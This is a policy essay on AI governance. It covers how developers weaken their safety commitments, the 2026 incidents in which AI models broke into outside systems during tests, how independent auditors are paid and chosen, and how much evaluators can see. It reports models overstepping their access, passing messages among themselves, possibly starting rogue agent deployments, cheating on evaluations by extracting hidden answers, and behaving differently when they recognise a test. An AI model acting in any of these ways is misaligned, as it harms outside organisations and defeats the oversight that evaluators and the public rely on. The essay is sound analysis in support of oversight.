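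Other companies changed their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's. The older version's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". The newer version also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If several developers adopt that rule, each one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to follow. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

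Google's pledge on weapons was much clearer than any of these. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. In the replacement principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which leaves room for a great deal of military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also abandoned bans on military uses between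 2024 and 2026.

### Improving a rule and escaping it

Companies reply that a sensible rule changes with the evidence, and this reply has some merit. Anthropic wrote its first policy when AI agents could do very little useful work, and some of its promises were bound to look wrong by 2026. A company that could never revise its framework would also write a much vaguer one. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company won't follow in practice.

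But it matters whether the new evidence is about the danger. If a developer finds that a test for bioweapons knowledge mostly measures reading comprehension, it should replace the test, because it has learned something about the danger. Anthropic made a similar argument when it said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its remark about competitors is different, because rivals had turned out to be fast, but models had not turned out to be safer than people feared in 2023. Google also cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, not new evidence that AI weapons were less harmful than it had thought.

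This strongly supports the premise that developers abandon promises nobody enforces, because it comes from the developer with the best grades. Anthropic reasoned as the example of companies A and B predicts. Even someone who thinks the decision was reasonable can conclude that a voluntary pause was never going to last.

Developers can also change a commitment just before it applies to them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some kinds of theft by insiders, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, but an airline can't rewrite a rule it is about to break, even though aviation rules also change often.

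Outsiders can more easily tell whether a developer has improved its policy or avoided a commitment when it publishes its reasons and a record of changes. Anthropic published both, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. GovAI thinks Anthropic's new risk reports are valuable but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything. Frequent revision also makes a policy harder to follow, and by 8 July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

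### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried unenforced promises for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade the American industry's trade association had set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to agree to ten principles and follow six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and keeping neighbours informed. In the early years the association didn't require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and it didn't punish those that ignored them.

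King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used about ten years of federal data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. They accounted for each plant's size and line of business, and for the toxicity of its emissions. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Emissions fell across the industry in those years, so members could truthfully advertise progress that non-members had also made. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

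The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. The same two economists estimated that membership cut a plant's accident rate by about two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people, often slowly enough that nobody can prove the cause. If AI is similar, developers will keep promises about faults that embarrass them in front of customers and neglect promises about harm to strangers.

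The parallel is imperfect. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, so a careless one could go unnoticed more easily than one of a dozen frontier developers can. That should make AI developers more likely to keep their promises. But chemical plants already had to obey pollution laws, so Responsible Care had far more government backing than AI companies' promises did before 2026, and its members still didn't cut emissions faster than non-members.

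The most useful difference is that American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they signed anything. King and Lenox could compare signatories with non-signatories only because of this requirement. Without it, the public would have had to judge Responsible Care mainly from its members' publicity. No comparable record exists for AI, and nearly all the leading American developers have signed the main commitments, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with.

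### The break-ins of 2026

Self-reporting had its biggest test in 2026, when models from four developers entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The incidents became known in several ways.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible; OpenAI said on 21 July that it was its own |
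| Claude models entered three organisations' systems, beginning in April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| A Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute reported it on 4 August |
| A Meta model entered another company's systems | The Information reported it in early August, and Meta confirmed it |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January | Anthropic disclosed it in September |
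| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | Google confirmed it in September |

Someone other than the developer gave the first account of three of the six incidents in the table. The software developer Willison sets out the order of events at Hugging Face, where the victim reported the incident first. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the Meta story. The British government's testers reported the incident in their own test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who both promote licensed verifiers, therefore overstate a little when they argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them.

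Anthropic's conduct is the best argument for trusting developers to report on themselves. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs, found three incidents within two days and published them within a week. It could probably have kept the incidents secret. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

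In September Anthropic also withdrew much of its July explanation of the incidents. It had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. It now thought that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed. A company that cared only about its image would have had no reason to publish the second account.

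But these disclosures were slow. Anthropic's oldest incident took place in January, and the public heard about it in September. Google's took place in May, Willison notes, and came out about four months later. Anthropic began its search only because its rival OpenAI had made an announcement, and OpenAI did so only after its victim had gone public. Developers also find it easier to admit an incident once a competitor has done so, so the first admission matters a great deal, but nobody can count on a developer to make it.

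It is also unknown what share of such incidents has become public. The table lists only those that have, so it omits any that a developer found and concealed, as well as any that no developer has found.

The second possibility looks like the bigger problem, because an honest company can have nothing to report if nobody has looked. Anthropic didn't know about its incidents for months. Neither did Irregular, the testing contractor involved, which also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out. In August OpenAI was still learning about its own incident, including that its models had been passing messages to one another beforehand.

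In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing and containment and for a legal duty to disclose. A duty to disclose would help with incidents that developers know about, but combining it with heavy fines for the incidents themselves would give developers a reason not to look for them. American aviation has partly addressed this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence since the 1970s. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

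Anthropic's January incident suggests another remedy, which is outside review. The company's first search missed the incident. Staff found the records in August while assembling files for METR to examine, and then widened the search from 141,006 test runs to about 481 million transcripts.

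## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the inspector

METR takes no money from developers, but most of the planned outside inspectors will depend on developers for income. Developers will choose and pay the auditors promised under the White House accord, the auditors Illinois requires from 2028, and, if the FRONTIER Act passes, the verifiers it provides for. Researchers have studied this arrangement in several industries where an inspector can lose a customer by inspecting honestly, and the best study comes from India.

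### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit of what they release into the air and water. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The rules look strict on paper. An audit team may cover no more than 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution board can strike off an auditor who files a false report. The board can also close a plant that breaks pollution limits.

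Nobody trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

The researchers and the pollution board ran an experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and put them under a new system for two years, which differed from the old one in four ways:

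- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

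The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges re-measured a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors.

Auditors chosen by the plants they inspected reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed 29 per cent of readings, compared with about 5 per cent under the new system.

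In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. Firms mostly stopped underreporting pollution when the plants they audited couldn't replace them, so dishonest auditors alone don't explain the problem under the old system.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but at ten times the limit it usually cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it. The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part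 of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the drop by a third to a half.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones mattered. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of the changes would do much alone. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could take the extra money without reporting more accurately, and one who faced re-checks but still needed customers would profit from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the re-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. The pollution board was convinced enough to begin assigning auditors at random in 2015. It had helped to run the study from the start, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists this as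 one reason the findings were used.

Supporters of developer-paid audits could reasonably object to treating Gujarat's 29 per cent as a forecast, because auditors there were cheap, obscure and barely supervised, while an AI auditor will work for one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The objection is weaker against the direction of the effect, which also appears in places with better supervision.

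### Garages and clothing factories

New York licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't win customers by charging less. They still want to keep their customers, because servicing and repairing a typical car brings in far more than the test does. An owner whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages. With each extra rival within a fifth of a mile, a garage passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect is small, but there is good evidence that competition caused it. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. The effect also appeared in older cars, whose tests are easier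 to rig, but hardly at all in newer ones. New garages responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones.

This is a problem for the case for licensed verifiers, which depends on competition and new entrants. Clark and Hadfield wanted private regulators to compete on price and convenience while government held the safety goal fixed. New York held the goal fixed too, but some garages competed by making it easier to pass. It also shows that other business from the customer may influence an inspector more than the inspection fee does. An AI auditor who charges a flat fee but hopes to sell the developer security consulting is in much the same position as the garage.

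In Gujarat the plants both chose and paid their auditors. Audits of the factories that make clothes, toys and electronics for Western brands help separate the effects of choosing and paying. Brands send auditors to check these factories for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits, and sometimes make the factory pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company. After accounting for lasting differences between factories, auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9 when the factory or its agent did. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little chance to look for a more lenient auditor.

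An 8 per cent drop is much less alarming than what happened in Gujarat. This suggests that paying the inspector matters less than being able to replace the inspector. The comparison is rough, because nobody re-checked the factories and the auditors paid by brands may also have missed many violations.

Short and colleagues also found that other factors mattered about as much as who paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations. All-male teams reported fewer than all-female or mixed teams. Better-trained teams reported more, and about four extra training courses made as much difference as who paid. An independent AI evaluator with poorly trained staff could easily do worse than a competent one paid by the developer.

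### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival S&P did the same in 1974, so for four years only Moody's was paid by the companies it graded.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds. Moody's gave higher grades until 1974. Once S&P, like Moody's, was charging issuers, its grades rose to match. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

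But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that the agencies became better at predicting defaults after issuers started paying, compared with agencies that investors paid. This is likely because a contract with the issuer gave them access to private information. Both findings could be true if S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it knew too little. For AI, this mostly supports giving inspectors access, which a law can require without letting the developer hire them. METR already gets private information from Anthropic without taking its money.

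The record before 2008 is much worse. Banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid the rating agencies to grade them, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could take its next deal to another. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies had to downgrade these securities in huge numbers, including more than 11,000 downgrades from AAA, the top grade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blames the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from the banks. It also blames too few staff and inaccurate models, which an agency paid by investors could have used too.

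Regulation made things worse by restricting some institutions to highly rated securities. A top rating was therefore worth money even to people who didn't believe it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that this reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the choice of who paid for them.

If that's right, the danger of letting AI developers choose their verifiers depends on how much a developer gains from a good report. Under Dean Ball's plan, a certificate would protect the developer from lawsuits, giving it a strong reason to seek a lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection and lets a developer launch a model after a bad assessment, so the developer has less reason to seek leniency. But people who want to strengthen the bill generally want assessments to have more force, which would make it matter more who picks the verifier.

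### What a verifier has to gain

In an invented example, a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the contract is worth $50 million. If the verifier fails the developer's safety measures, the chance of losing the contract rises by 60 percentage points, so honesty costs it $30 million on average. If it passes them leniently instead, there's a 5 per cent chance that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which is worth $200 million, so leniency costs it $10 million on average. The verifier is therefore $20 million better off on average if it's lenient.

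| Arrangement | Average cost of failing the developer | Average cost of a soft pass | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the verifier | $30 million | $10 million | Leniency |
| Developer chooses, and there is no licence to lose | $30 million | Only damage to reputation | Leniency |
| Developer chooses, but re-checks catch 20 per cent of soft passes | $30 million | $40 million | Honesty |
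| A third party assigns the verifier | Nothing | $10 million | Honesty |

Under the last arrangement, the verifier's income is the same whatever it reports, because the developer can't replace the verifier. The $30 million disappears, and even a small chance of losing the licence makes honesty the better choice. It makes little difference whether the developer still pays, as long as someone else sets the price and chooses the verifier.

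The White House accord resembles the second row, since it gives nobody a licence to revoke.

Honesty could also be the more profitable choice without any reform. Leniency pays only if failing the developer raises the chance of losing the contract by more than 20 percentage points. If the increase were only 11 points, honesty would cost $5.5 million and leniency wouldn't pay. A verifier with a great reputation might well be below the threshold, since a developer that fired METR after a bad report would look terrible. A new firm with one client and no reputation would probably be above it.

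### Taking the choice away from developers

The AI Frontiers essay that proposed compulsory insurance makes this complaint about licensed verifiers generally, including those in Connecticut's pilot. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help a company defend itself in court. The essay is right about the conflict of interest, though insurance isn't the only way to address it.

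One of the FRONTIER Act's safeguards is that a compliance auditor's fee can't depend on the result. This is sensible, but it leaves the $30 million at stake, because the verifier in the example already charges the same fee whether the developer passes or fails, and it fears losing next year's fee. Another safeguard, sending the verifier's report to the government and the developer at the same time, is more useful, but it doesn't help if the verifier softened the draft on its own.

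The threat to revoke a licence works only if officials would carry it out. If there are three verifiers and the government revokes one licence, some of the largest developers may have nobody to assess them for months. PolicyRisk notes that the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether the market has enough capacity. Officials would then at least know when there were too few verifiers for them to carry out the threat.

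Congress could fix most of this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers from the list of licensed ones. California's ASSURE Act would have the state assign evaluators. But a verifier that gets work however well it performs has less reason to do the work well, so someone has to check the quality. In one respect this is easier for AI than for factories, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while the smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. It is harder to check the judgements an IVO has to make, such as whether a company's managers would really listen to its safety staff, because a second team has no reading to compare.

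A verifier also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields like finance, and AI is surely one of those fields. But the factory audits are a reason not to let the same people stay indefinitely.

Politics may be the biggest obstacle. After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an outside body would assign rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products, and to set it up unless the SEC found something better. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports that SEC staff recommended more research. The SEC held a public discussion the next year and didn't adopt the system. If a crisis on that scale didn't stop issuers from choosing their own raters, AI companies will probably be able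 to keep choosing their own inspectors for a while.

Developers could also set up an independent system themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of between $10 million and $50 million at the time of writing. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate the assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum would start the fund.

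Pooling the money helps even if developers can leave. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund that divides it equally among five verifiers. If one developer leaves over a bad report, each verifier loses $2 million a year. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, the expected loss to each verifier over five years is $6 million. That is $4 million less than the $10 million cost of a soft pass, so a verifier still does slightly better by reporting honestly.

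But the fund itself stands to lose $30 million on average, so its managers now have the problem that the verifier used to have. They could give the next assignment to someone more accommodating without asking anyone to change a report. Koivula and Tlaie want to punish companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund can't do much to a member that is already leaving. A compulsory levy would solve this and would be a fairly small change to their plan.

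### What not-for-profit status adds

The argument so far applies whether the verifier is a business or a charity. A non-profit verifier in the example would lose the same $10 million a year if the developer left. If a fifth of that money would have been profit at a commercial firm, the firm's owners would bear $6 million of the $30 million average loss. A non-profit has no owners to bear that part, but it would still lose the other $24 million, which pays for staff and computers in either case. That is more than the $10 million cost of a soft pass, so the non-profit is also better off financially if it is lenient.

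Some indirect evidence suggests that pressure from owners matters. After Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, managers pushed employees to focus on revenue and market share, employees later testified. Its credit ratings also became more generous compared with those of S&P, which had belonged to a listed company throughout. This suggests that an inspector with no shareholders would face less pressure to please clients, although Moody's was a for-profit business both before and after the change.

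Direct comparisons of non-profit and for-profit inspectors doing the same job are very hard to find. One was possible in Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have to use engineering colleges and similar institutions as auditors, but the experiment there covered only plants that use private firms. It did show that for-profit auditors can become much more honest without changing their legal form.

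Non-profits are not immune to pressure from customers. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that non-profit liver-transplant centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Although the centres were treating patients rather than inspecting them, they were also reporting on people whose business they wanted.

Hospital accreditation is closer to the AI case. The Joint Commission, a non-profit, inspects most American hospitals. The hospitals pay it and can switch to another accreditor. It very rarely withdraws accreditation, and government inspectors who re-check a sample of hospitals have repeatedly found serious problems that accreditors missed. FINRA, another non-profit funded by fees from the firms it inspects, has drawn similar complaints of leniency. Neither case shows whether a commercial inspector would have done better or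 worse.

Non-profit status has a clear practical advantage in attracting donations. METR can turn down developers' money because foundations and governments are willing to fund it instead. A commercial verifier would struggle to find donors. The non-profit then has to keep its donors happy, rather than clients. A developer also can't buy a troublesome non-profit as it could buy a start-up, although OpenAI's history shows that a non-profit can turn much of itself into another kind of organization.

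These advantages matter most where developers would otherwise choose and pay the inspector. Where a public body assigns the work and a levy pays for it, commercial firms get most of the same protection, and excluding them would shrink an already small supply of competent inspectors. If the ASSURE Act passes, California could study the remaining difference between non-profits and commercial firms by giving one of each a copy of the same model, asking both for a report, and having a third team check what each missed.

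## Whether outsiders can see and understand enough

An inspector whom the developer can't choose or dismiss still needs to see the relevant evidence to be useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested models shortly before release and through an API, which lets other people's software send questions to a model. The break-ins of 2026 happened during security testing, and an evaluator with only API access could not have inspected the monitoring and containment that failed.

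### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument against relying on black-box tests, in which a tester can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. It argues that auditors also need access to those workings and information about how the company built the model and uses it.

Anyone can test the public product to find out whether it gives ordinary customers dangerous advice and which tricks get past its safeguards. But if it won't explain how to grow a virus, the tester can't tell whether safeguards blocked the answer or the model lacks the information. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). A developer with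 100 million tasks in its logs would have about 10,000 examples.

Testing the model without its safeguards shows evaluators the worst it could do if those safeguards failed. Some developers also let evaluators read the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, which can show it planning to cheat. Neither kind of access reveals how the company uses the model or whether the company has a stronger one it hasn't disclosed.

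An evaluator with access to a model's inner workings can calculate which change to a question would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing thousands of times. The evaluator can also train the model a little further. If a few hours of training bring out a dangerous skill, the model was close to having it already, and a thief who stole the weights could do the same. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from the billions of numbers inside it. Few evaluators have this kind of access, which Brundage and colleagues found was "highly limited" at the end of 2025.

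Only the company's records and staff can show whether it followed its own rules, and they can also show what it left out in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The two versions are consistent, but someone reading only the public one could easily imagine a number well below two.

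Records are much less useful without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. An engineer can say which ten matter and why the company dropped a test. Even then, an auditor may not learn about a decision that nobody wrote down or wants to discuss.

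An auditor with only one of these kinds of access can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose main product is well controlled while a riskier system, perhaps an internal tool with wider permissions, goes unexamined.

### AVERI's four levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues set out AVERI's answer, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, so an audit with a high AAL could still find that a company's safety practices are terrible.

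| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks | API access to several versions, with safeguards on and off; raw reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; unredacted safety documents; staff across several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
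| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for years | All models in full; any record, process or person; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, on the assumption that it may be cheating | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of chips and buildings at short notice; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

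An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion is useful, but it relies heavily on what the company told the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that it had not missed any large training run, and someone other than the developer would have to pay it. AAL-4 is for agreements between governments that don't trust each other, such as a safety deal between the United States and China.

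In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached AAL-1. They wanted every frontier developer to reach at least that level and the leading ones to move to AAL-2, which they thought feasible by the middle of the year. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure about both dates and about the costs.

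### What evaluators got to see in 2026

METR's recent work shows how much access varies, even for one evaluator.

| METR's work | Time and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March; each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information about their use | A pilot, covering one month |
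| Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, March | One person for three weeks | Only some of the monitoring systems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol before release, June | The final model and a version without safeguards; raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face hack, July and August | Six days on site, with Redwood Research; records of what the agents did | No questions to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data |
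| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Ten working days of API access; 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic; a questionnaire; one staff interview | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release, September | Ten working days of API access for five test tasks | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, August to October | Eleven weeks; internal performance, computing and staffing data; staff surveys; about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; heavy redactions |

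The wider access produced more worrying findings than any API test could have. After METR looked inside the four companies, its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Charnock and colleagues report that the one METR employee at Anthropic found several weaknesses in the monitoring that the company hadn't known about.

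METR also reviews what developers write about themselves. It received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged that the report generally presented the evidence clearly (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)). For another report, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

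On AVERI's scale, the pre-release tests look like AAL-1. The eleven-week review at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as access to computing records and interviews, but an AAL-2 auditor could also examine the models' inner workings and remove every safeguard. So the best practice has moved up the scale since January, though only at companies that agreed to it.

The UK AI Security Institute has had unusually deep access to safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the Institute unreleased versions of its protections against biological misuse, let it test with some of them switched off, and shown it the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous requests. The Institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Such access is valuable because an outsider who can see why a safeguard let something through can find the next weakness much faster. But it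 covers only one part of the company's defences, on terms the company accepted.

### Seeing it and saying it

An evaluator can learn much more than the public does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded after its eleven weeks that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust because of the redactions, which Anthropic said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

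METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is not allowed to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since no developer would explain its training methods to people who were free to publish them. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, which would at least let somebody outside the company check the redactions.

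### Models that behave for the examiner

Good access helps less if the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so the change in behaviour is harder to spot.

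Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, which is a reason to use artificial tests as well as samples. Samples of real use show whether test results carry over to ordinary work, and artificial tests can put a model in situations it hasn't encountered yet.

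Access to a model's inner workings gives evaluators another way to look for signs that it behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Evaluators can't do this through an API alone, though the method can't prove that a model has stopped suspecting a test.

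Models also cheat on tests, which can distort results even when the model doesn't suspect it is being watched. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. Without the model's raw reasoning and a close look at the records, an evaluator could have mistaken some of the cheating for skill.

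### The Volkswagen problem

A company can also make its product behave differently during an inspection. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads.

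*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) calls the same danger in AI the "Volkswagen problem". A developer could give evaluators an unusually careful version of its model, keep a riskier one for internal use, or tell staff what to say in interviews. There is no evidence that a frontier developer has done this to METR. But METR could easily have missed it, because audits at the two lower levels aren't designed to catch a company that lies skilfully.

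Testing the public product from anonymous accounts is the nearest equivalent of testing a car on ordinary roads. An auditor can put the same questions many times to both the public product and the version the company supplied, then compare the patterns of answers. If they differ more than chance would explain, the company should explain why. This comparison also helps detect models that behave better for evaluators, but it can't reveal a model that the public never uses.

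Auditors can look for hidden models by checking how a developer uses its computing power. Suppose a developer's chips can do 100 units of work a month, and its records account for 97. The other 3 might be idle machines or a secret training run, but the auditor knows that a secret run could use at most 3 units a month. If that is far too little to train a dangerous model, the gap doesn't matter much. This method works only if the developer can't fake its records, and making them hard to fake is much of the purpose of AAL-3 and AAL-4.

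### Measuring the right thing

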